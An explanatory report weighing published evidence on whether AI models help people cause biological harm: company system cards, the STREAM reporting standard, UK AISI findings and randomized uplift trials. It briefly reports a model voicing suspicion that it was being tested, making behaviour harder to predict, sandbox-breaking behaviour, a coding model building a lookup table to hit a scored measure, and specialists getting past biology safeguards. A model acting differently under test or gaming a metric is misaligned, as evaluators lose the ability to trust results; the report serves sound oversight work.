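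The newest models pose a further problem for testing. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. There is no sign that the model held back on biology, but a company that relies on tests has to be able to rule that out.

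### Companies that publish less

The six companies without an uplift trial in the Future of Life Institute's tally were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, although Meta's card for Llama 4 mentions a trial with novices without giving its results. DeepSeek appears to have published nothing about biological testing.

The silence matters more for these two companies than it would for Anthropic, because both release models that anyone can download. A downloaded model keeps working whatever the company later decides, and users can remove its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues say published testing is most needed for such releases, since the company often cannot reverse them.

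Alarming statements about biological risk come mostly from the companies that test and publish the most, which makes their models look the most dangerous. A ranking of companies by their number of worrying findings would therefore partly reflect how open they are.

### Checking a card against STREAM

STREAM is a way to check whether a company has published enough for others to judge its tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Only information in the report itself counts, not details the company published elsewhere.

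The table applies the six groups to Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4. This is a rough reading, not an official score, because the first version of STREAM is for question tests and says it is not sufficient for uplift trials.

| Group and number of criteria | What to look for | The Opus 4 planning trial |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance, 3 | Who the threat is, and which result would count as safe or dangerous | Mostly there: people with basic technical backgrounds, and a line at 2.8 times |
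| Test construction and grading, 9 | Number and type of tasks, who graded, how far graders agreed | Partly: one planning task, which Deloitte graded with a detailed rubric |
| Model elicitation, 3 | Version tested, safeguards on or off, effort to get the best out of the model | Partly: Claude with its safeguards removed |
| Model performance, 3 | Average or best score, with a range of uncertainty | Partly: 2.53 times, without a range |
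| Baseline, 5 | Who the comparison group were, and their time and resources | Partly: 8 to 10 people per group, basic internet, up to two days; no qualifications |
| Interpretation, 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, time to think, disagreements | Partly: ASL-3 safeguards applied, with some thresholds and results kept private |

Even with this many gaps, the card is one of the better ones. Gupta and colleagues note that none of the existing reports the STREAM team assessed met all the criteria.

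A reader who knows no biology can still use some of the criteria. One covers how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, because companies have sometimes allowed only days or hours. Another covers whether anyone involved disagreed with the verdict. Companies can leave out dangerous details without losing marks if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it.

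STREAM has limits that its authors acknowledge. It grades the reporting, not the test, so a company could get full marks for carefully describing a bad experiment. Its authors include staff of METR and SecureBio, two organisations that evaluate AI companies' models. This gives them a good idea of what companies can reasonably disclose, but it also means they are not complete outsiders.

### Incentives in both directions

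A company that wants to release a model has a reason to play down what it can do. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Without going that far, an AI company could report results only for the version with safeguards switched on, which would make the model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them.

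Safeguards also cost money, since customers dislike having their questions blocked. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In early testing, its filters blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than those of Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust. The percentage alone isn't enough to confirm this, though it may well be true, because a more precise filter can block fewer harmless questions and just as many dangerous ones.

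Companies can gain from alarm too. A model that might help make a weapon sounds very capable. Warnings can also influence legislation, and large companies can usually absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for rules that would let the US government halt models it judged too powerful, according to *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. At the same time he announced that Anthropic would put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks as a precaution. Anthropic's shares rose 8%, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cited the Financial Times. Share prices move for many reasons, but the delay evidently did not frighten investors.

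Anthropic has also drawn attention to misuse of its own product. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company said it had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the motive for such a disclosure is marketing or candour, so it is more useful to ask how much a particular statement hurt the company.

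By that test, Anthropic's decision in 2025 to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 is fairly credible, because the result was below the company's own line and a more relaxed reading would have let it avoid the new restrictions. Saying in late 2026 that another model has CB-1 capabilities burdens the company much less, since the filters already exist. A verdict that a model is below CB-2 lets the company avoid whatever stricter measures the threshold would bring, so this is where it would benefit from playing down the risk. The evidence for these verdicts is also mostly expert opinion. They may be right, as the outside reviewers quoted above think, but they need independent checking more than the others do.

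The companies reply that only they can test a model without its safeguards before release, but they can also let outsiders do it. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release, although the article mentions them in connection with unsafe behaviour, not biology. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 complain that Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version to assess other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks.

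One proposal is that an assessor should see all the non-public data behind a company's verdict, question the company and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that, before testing begins, a company should tell a government institute which results would change the company's verdict. This would prevent the company from changing the threshold afterwards to get a model released, or from presenting an ordinary result as alarming.

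## Judging tests run by government AI institutes

A government AI institute is an obvious candidate to check a company's assessment of its own model, because it has no product to sell. The UK founded AISI in 2023, and the American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of the public information about government tests of AI in biology is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the institute's first two years of testing.

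### What an institute adds

AISI has its own private test questions, more than 280 each in biology and chemistry. When a company tests its models on published questions, the answers may already be in their training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. AISI can also put the same questions to models from different companies, sometimes before the models are released.

AISI grades written protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) on a 10-point scale, where a score below 5 means an essential component is missing. Its researchers checked a selection of the protocols in a wet lab to see whether the grades were realistic.

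Because AISI is part of the government, its staff can talk to officials who see classified reports, and MI5 can draw on its findings. In principle, this access helps AISI choose tasks that real attackers find difficult. Outsiders cannot confirm that it does, because AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests.

### What it still needs from companies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on AI companies for most of the models it tests. It writes that the companies give it access through an API, which lets it query a model on their servers without holding a copy. Sometimes it gets a model before release, or with different safeguards from the public version. It often can't fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), and it limits how much computing power each test uses. For these reasons, it warns that it may underestimate what models can do, especially for a determined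 attacker.

Companies take part voluntarily. In September 2025 AISI described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December and, in May 2026, a collaboration with Microsoft that includes testing for high-risk capabilities. Because a company can stop giving access, an institute that needs to test its next model has some reason not to embarrass it over the current one. There is no sign that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but a law that made access compulsory would remove the worry.

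Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) wanted to include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in *ReproBAIT*, a biology study that AISI published with SecureBio in October 2026, but the model refused the task. They instead used the strongest models that would attempt it. The refusals may mean that Anthropic's safeguards worked as intended, but they also prevented the study from measuring what the model could do.

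Institutes have more freedom with models that anyone can download. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested two of these, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, both Chinese.

### The figures in the Trends Report

The table lists the report's main biology claims, the details AISI gives about them, and the details readers would need but the report leaves out.

| Claim | Details given | Details missing |
|---|---|---|
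| AISI has tested more than 30 advanced systems | Focus on models released from 2022 to October 2025 | Names; how many it tested in biology |
| Models score up to 60% above experts on open questions | Over 280 questions in biology; experts scored 38%; 10 attempts per question | Number of experts and their working conditions; names of models; the questions |
| Models are up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting | Experts scored 44% in biology | Number of questions and experts; names of models |
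| Non-experts with AI have 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery | Confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9 | Success rates; group sizes; level of the interval; names of models; participants' backgrounds |
| Novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model | Heavier users were more likely to succeed | Tasks; numbers; success rates; any comparison group; names of models; interval |

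Some of the missing details may be in the separate posts on method to which AISI links for its question tests and protocol scoring.

AISI's total of 30 systems covers all its subjects, including cyber attacks and persuasion, and AISI notes that it doesn't apply every method in every subject. The total therefore doesn't show that AISI found biological risk in 30 systems. AISI also doesn't label which results came from models with their usual safeguards, so readers can't tell how much of the measured ability was available to the public.

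### Better than which experts?

AISI's percentages are relative to the experts' scores, as are those in the International AI Safety Report's chart. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. They scored 44% on troubleshooting, so a model that did almost 90% better scored about 83%.

AISI's experts are also a broader group than "PhD-level" suggests. The caption defines them as people with doctorates "or equivalent professionals", such as someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a lot about regulation but very little about why an experiment failed. AISI does not report how many of its experts had such a background, but if many did, the baseline would be low for questions about laboratory technique.

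The troubleshooting questions are a subset of the same question sets, so the 60% and 90% figures overlap. The troubleshooting figure comes from written questions about common problems, with AI models grading the answers. AISI's summary describes the models as better than experts "at providing troubleshooting support for wet lab experiments", which sounds as though both had coached people in a laboratory. AISI writes that checking the automatic graders remains a significant focus of its work. In a similar AISI test with photographs, a model first beat the experts in mid-2025, in two of three sets of tasks.

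These results still add something to the companies' evidence. AISI sells no models and used private questions, yet it too found that models outscore specialists on written biology tests. It also reported that models could do parts of the work of designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to complete a design from start to finish.

The finding on safeguards is more favourable to the companies. AISI compared two systems released six months apart and found that its specialists needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the newer one's protections against biological misuse. They still succeeded, as they had with every system they tested. The comparison covers only two unnamed systems, and AISI notes that getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

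### What "almost five times" means

AISI compared non-experts who used AI models to write protocols for viral recovery (recreating a virus in a laboratory) with a group who had only the internet. It reports that the people with models had 4.7 times the *odds* of writing a feasible protocol, which is easy to misread as being 4.7 times as likely to write one.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20% chance of success gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If $p_0$ is the success rate with the internet alone, then the success rate with a model is

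$$p_1 = \frac{4.7\,p_0}{1 - p_0 + 4.7\,p_0}$$

AISI does not give $p_0$ in the report. The starting rates in this table are invented to show how much depends on it.

| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model | How many times as likely | Still fail with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.5 in 100 | 4.5 | 95.5 in 100 |
| 5 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 4.0 | 80 in 100 |
| 20 in 100 | 54 in 100 | 2.7 | 46 in 100 |
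| 50 in 100 | 82 in 100 | 1.6 | 18 in 100 |

In the first row, "almost five times as likely" is nearly right, but hardly anyone succeeds. In the last row, half the people could already do the task without AI. The third row would worry officials most, because 34 more people in every 100 write a feasible protocol with AI, although the multiple is only 2.7.

The confidence interval gives a rough clue to which row is most realistic. For a simple comparison in which each person writes one protocol, the uncertainty in an odds ratio is

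$$SE(\ln OR) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{d}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of people who succeeded and failed with a model, and $c$ and $d$ are the same numbers for the internet group. If 2.8 to 7.9 is a standard 95% interval, the left-hand side is about 0.26. With equal groups, AISI would have needed at least 130 people in each. It would have needed about 390 in each if 5% succeeded with the internet alone, and nearly 1,800 if 1% did. Recruiting that many people is expensive, so the starting rate was probably not tiny, and "almost five times as likely" is probably an overstatement. This reasoning wouldn't hold if each participant wrote several protocols or if AISI used a more complicated statistical model. If AISI published the two success rates, nobody would need to guess.

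Press coverage made the finding sound stronger. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the odds as "almost five times more likely" and added that AISI "tested the capability in a real-world wet lab". AISI describes checking selected protocols in a laboratory to validate its scoring. It does not claim that any of the non-experts carried out their own protocols. Like Anthropic's planning trials, the study tested what participants could write.

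### The unpublished studies with novices

AISI's statement about laboratory work is the closest to what governments fear, and the report gives less evidence for it than for its other statements. AISI writes that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an ...". It adds only that novices who interacted more with the model during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

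The claim that novices "can succeed" with a model would be true if 1 in 50 had managed it, or if all of them had and would have done so without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows why the comparison group is important. In this trial, part-funded by the Frontier Model Forum, 68.8% of novices with models succeeded at cell culture (keeping living cells healthy through several rounds of growth), but so did 55.3% of those with only the internet, far more than the researchers had expected. Without the comparison group, the 68.8% success rate would look like proof of what AI can do for a beginner.

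The link between heavier use and success is also ambiguous. The model's advice may have helped, but keen participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder, and people whose experiments were going well may have had more to ask about. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in their cell-culture task and found no clear one. The odds ratio was 1.39 with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could have been unrelated to success or could have gone with much better results. This doesn't refute AISI's observation, since its participants, models and tasks may have been different, but it is a reason not to treat that observation as evidence that using a model more causes more success.

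### What AISI published on biology in 2026

AISI's blog had two posts under its "Chem-Bio" label in 2026 up to late November, both dated 26 October. Neither was about whether a chatbot could help a beginner make a weapon. In cyber security, by contrast, AISI published assessments of named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

One post was about removing risky data before training as a safeguard for biological AI models that anyone can download. AISI found this effective and selective but not necessarily durable. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for data on viral proteins, with the lost abilities returning after further training.

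The other post presented work by Muthupandiyan and colleagues. Some developers of biological design tools keep their code private to prevent misuse, and the researchers wanted to know whether an AI coding agent could rebuild such a tool from the published paper alone. They gave four models 12 hours and the training data for each attempt, but no internet access. The models tried to reproduce selected functions of three tools, using either the full paper or only its abstract. Each model made three attempts per tool with each of these sources, for 72 attempts in all.

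The researchers scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's result on one measure. On the simplest tool, which designs molecules, all four models averaged between 99% and 102%. On ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the full paper. Muthupandiyan and colleagues claim only that it had concentrated on the measure they were scoring, not that it had built a better tool.

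The results for the hardest tool, RFdiffusion3, are the best argument for publishing methods. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% in both conditions, but the researchers counted this as a failure because 86% to 98% of the protein structures it produced were near-identical to known ones. The model had built a lookup table of existing structures instead of a tool that could generate new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempt scored 60%, although its structures lacked a feature found in almost all those from the original tool. Its other two attempts from the full paper scored 7.4% and 1.1%.

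An aggregated chart of best scores, in the style of the Trends Report, could have shown the hardest task as solved. Readers can avoid that mistake because Muthupandiyan and colleagues published every run and explained what went wrong. They also acknowledge that models may have seen the papers or code during training, and that three tools are too few for firm conclusions about difficulty.

The study concerns software, and the researchers did not ask the models to make anything in a laboratory. It is evidence about whether developers can protect a design tool by withholding its code, not about what novices can do.

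### The American institute

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, access and staff. Later that year they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI before release. Both models are too old for any findings about biology to settle an argument about the models of 2026.

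In July 2026 the two institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. That result is not evidence that Chinese models are also behind in biology. On the ProteinMPNN task with the full paper, Kimi K3 averaged 92.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5%, which is effectively a tie given how much the attempts varied. Claude Opus 5 was well ahead of both. This is one narrow task, but it shows that a model's rank in one subject may not carry over to another.

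Company documents also report American government testing. The Claude Opus 4 card, for example, relies on both institutes for chemical risk. The card gives the company's account of a government finding, which is weaker evidence than a statement from the institute itself, because the institute might have tested a different version of the model or attached conditions that the company left out.

### What an institute could safely publish

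AISI acknowledges that it publishes only some of its results. In its December 2025 post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it wrote that it had until then "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies", and it described the report as a selection of aggregated results. AISI also assesses models against the companies' own capability thresholds, but the report includes none of those results, which would be the most useful government evidence for checking verdicts like Anthropic's on CB-2.

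There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Published details of the tasks could show an attacker which steps are hardest and which models help most with them. Companies could train on published questions, which would make the tests useless. An institute that embarrassed a company by publishing confidential results might also lose access to the company's next model, leaving the government less informed.

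These reasons do not apply equally to everything AISI left out. The number of participants, their qualifications and the success rates in both groups would not help an attacker much. The names of models are more sensitive, but companies' system cards already give biology scores for named models, and AISI names models when it reports on cyber attacks. Muthupandiyan and colleagues withheld the name of one commercial tool but still published enough for others to criticise the study. Hong and colleagues published their full trial design and success rates after an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts considered the risks and authorised publication.

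Without such details, reviewers can't tell whether the experts were suitable, whether the control group had a fair chance or whether a high score came from a shortcut. This is more of a problem because UK government officials, in the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), promised a "clear, authoritative picture" of what advanced AI can and cannot do. But AISI's own appendix warns that results from controlled tests may not carry over to the real world.

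AISI also has an interest in how people read its findings, though not a commercial one. In its review of 2025, AISI wrote that the trends in the report show why it matters to have this capacity inside government. That may well be right, but rapid progress in AI also helps AISI argue for its own funding.

AISI wrote in the Trends Report that it aimed to release more of its research on how people use models in the laboratory, but neither of its two biology posts in 2026 was about that research. Until AISI publishes the numbers, its statement about novices deserves about as much weight as a company's description of its own unpublished trial.

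## Judging controlled trials of AI help in biology

AISI has published only summaries of its laboratory studies with novices, but researchers elsewhere have published similar work with group sizes and success rates. Most of these uplift trials are designed like drug trials. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, and markers score the results without knowing who had it. Without random assignment, the most able volunteers might all choose the model, and their better results would look like an effect of the model.

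### The choices that decide the answer

The same model can look useless in one trial and alarming in another, partly because the participants differ. People with no training may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while specialists may already know most of what the model can tell them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts from neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

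The control group has to work without AI, which is hard to arrange now that search engines put AI-written answers above their results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, lists unauthorised AI use by the control group among the main threats to a trial, because it shrinks the gap between the groups. Another threat is a model update partway through the trial. The guidelines also show that organisations define "uplift" differently. RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while AISI uses it for help that bad actors could use to cause real harm.

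Researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. If the model keeps refusing and participants gain nothing from it, the result is poor evidence about what the model could do without the refusals.

The task in a trial may be a written plan, a set of computer problems or work in a wet lab, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. Marking a plan out of ten picks up small improvements, many of which would not affect whether the plan worked. A pass or fail for a whole laboratory project is closer to what officials worry about, but a person who failed at the last step gets the same result as one who never started.

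The number of participants largely determines a trial's statistical power, which is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. A trial with low power will probably show "no significant difference" whether or not AI helps, and readers often mistake this for evidence that AI does not help.

### Planning on paper

The earliest exercise had no control group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that asked students without a science background to find out whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them relevant information within an hour. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make the most dangerous agents widely accessible as soon as anyone credibly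 identified them.

The exercise shows that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject with students. But no comparison group spent the same hour with a search engine, so we can't tell what the chatbots added. Nobody tried to carry out the advice either.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) added the missing comparison between planning an attack with and without a chatbot. RAND asked teams playing attackers to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Twelve of the teams had three members, who could each spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Experts then graded how workable the plans were on a 9-point scale.

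Gupta and colleagues report that RAND had 15 teams in all and that the difference between conditions had a p-value of 0.64. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. If RAND divided the 12 three-person teams evenly, each condition had only four, and one unusually good team could have moved its condition's average by more than either gap.

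Some teams in the RAND trial struggled with the chatbots' safeguards, so partway through the researchers added a team with a lot of experience of language models. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that it scored almost double the average of the corresponding teams. The RAND researchers concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a chatbot. One hand-picked team is not enough to establish why it did better, but its score suggests that the trial may have partly measured how well people coped with refusals.

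OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, 25 people had GPT-4 and the internet, and 25 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five written tasks, which covered the stages from idea to release and typically took about three hours in total. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, and its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

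Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and found none of the differences statistically significant. It made 50 comparisons, testing five measures on five tasks in two groups. Two or three of these would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance alone, so OpenAI set a stricter threshold for each. However, OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that were the only thing it had tested.

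OpenAI's trial does not show that AI helps experts more than students. The experts appeared to gain more than three times as much, but OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students might have gained more with the research version.

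In the trial of written plans that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, the people who revised their plans with the model had an extra day, while the group that had only the internet did not come back for a second day. A plan will often get better with another day's work, so comparing the revised plans with the internet-only group's plans could overstate how much the model helped with revision. The first-day comparison between people who planned with and without the model does not have this problem.

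### Ten people in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI help with practical laboratory work. The ten participants were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and none had worked in a wet lab. Over about three days, they tried to get harmless bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had the internet alone.

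Three of the five people with o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who did not have it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Tests of the samples for proinsulin confirmed three and two. Someone could therefore cite this study as showing that AI tripled the success rate, or that it helped one extra person. If the model made no difference, luck would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. One sentence in the paper also mistakenly reports one second-attempt success in the internet group where the table shows two, a difference of 20 percentage points in a group of five.

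The staff also advised participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the task was too easy to separate the groups well. They argue that such studies should record in detail how people use the model rather than aim for statistical significance. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Such observations help explain how AI helps or misleads beginners, but governments still need quantitative results to estimate how much the risk has risen.

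### Novices at a computer

The largest effect in the published trials comes from tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI could switch between models from several companies. In their abstract, Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase.

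The figure is an odds ratio, like AISI's 4.7. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate. This is still a big improvement, and the interval around the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Of the 57 novices, ten had no scientific or technical background. They answered the six sets of shorter questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single longer task. Comparing each of the ten people's results with and without AI was efficient, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general.

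Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible. On SecureBio's virology test, they scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2%. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as having "ample time". Models working alone usually did better than the novices who used them. A novice could therefore have gained marks by copying the model's answer, which is not possible when the task is to keep cells alive.

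AI made no clear difference in one set, a virology design exercise, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's help in the other sets may have come from finding and explaining the right material. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused requests.

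Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, this is the share who gave no indication of difficulty, which would include anyone who did not mention the subject. The researchers may also have counted some people once for each set of problems they worked on. Another figure in the same discussion, 83.1%, cannot come from 57 or fewer participants, while both figures fit a total of 77.

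### Four people against five

In the largest laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, but half were from biological fields, so many were not new to the subject.

Hong and colleagues set five harmless tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They registered the main comparison in advance, which was whether a person completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had no human guidance and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the safety filters. The staff who assessed samples did not know which group each one came from.

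Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's rate was slightly lower, but the groups differed by only one person. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

The trial was the right size for the results that the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Instead, nearly everyone failed. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

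$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate without AI and $p_1$ the rate with it. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 0.05 significance threshold and 0.84 to a power of 80%. If $p_0$ is 6.6% and $p_1$ is 22%, $n$ comes to 77. The trial could therefore reliably detect only a rise to about 22%, which would have meant 17 people finishing with AI instead of 5 without.

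Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. If AI had nearly doubled the number of people who finished, the trial would probably have missed it.

Which error is worse depends on the purpose of the trial. OpenAI argued in 2024 that when a trial is meant to give early warning, missing a real danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm, although standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends guarding against false alarms even more strictly when a claim is new, with a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05. Under that rule, Hong and colleagues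 could reliably have detected only a rise to about 28% or more. Such caution makes sense for a claim that AI is a good tutor, but for a danger on this scale it would keep almost any affordable trial from finding a significant effect.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices can do a task with the internet alone, this means about 28 could do it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. The results are therefore consistent with AI hindering novices, making no difference or more than doubling their success rate. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least somewhat.

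For the three central tasks together, the same model gives 1.32, although the raw count slightly favoured the internet group. The model pools information across the individual tasks, and the AI group had higher success rates in four of the five. The method is reasonable with so few successes, but the researchers chose it after the trial, so its result is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered.

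The detailed results also suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But leaving out people who dropped out can undo the benefit of random assignment, and the difference among all 153 participants narrowly missed significance.

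Participants' impressions did not reliably show how much AI helped. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares this trial with the one by Zhang and colleagues and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The figures alone do not prove that the laboratory effect is smaller, because Zhang and colleagues' interval, which corresponds to an improvement of roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times, just overlaps with Hong and colleagues' range. The conclusion is still plausible, since the two trials used models of the same generation and laboratory work cannot be done by copying out a model's answer.

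### Who was behind the trials, and which models they tested

| Trial | Models | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | Chatbots available by mid-2023 | A course at MIT |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Two models from summer 2023 | RAND |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4, in a version from mid-2023 | OpenAI, with Gryphon Scientific |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI's o1 | Los Alamos's own research fund; OpenAI supplied the model |
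| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Mainly models from the first half of 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Staff of SecureBio and of Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 families; GPT-5 for the last two weeks | Active Site, a research group, with grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | A model before its release | Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights |

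AI companies had some part in at least four of the seven trials. Their part in the largest laboratory trial is easy to overlook because no AI company published it. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, and it and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board. The board authorised publication, so the industry's representative had a voice in that decision. Hong and colleagues state that funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. They also thank staff of six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for helping to design and run the study.

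A result showing little effect is convenient for companies that want to sell their models. Hong and colleagues registered their plans, had an independent statistician assign the groups and published their code, which made it hard for a funder to tilt the outcome once the trial was designed. A funder would have had more room to influence the design itself, for instance the difficulty of the tasks. The tasks proved too hard for the trial to give a clear answer, but the pilot tests and outside forecasts had both pointed to much higher success rates, so an honest misjudgement is the likelier explanation.

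### How the results age

A finding that AI did not help becomes outdated faster than a finding that it did. A better model may help people who gained nothing from a 2023 model. If people gained a lot on a particular task, users of a newer model will probably gain at least as much, unless the company has tightened its safeguards. The RAND and OpenAI trials therefore provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues' trial is more relevant, but most of its models were about 18 months old by then.

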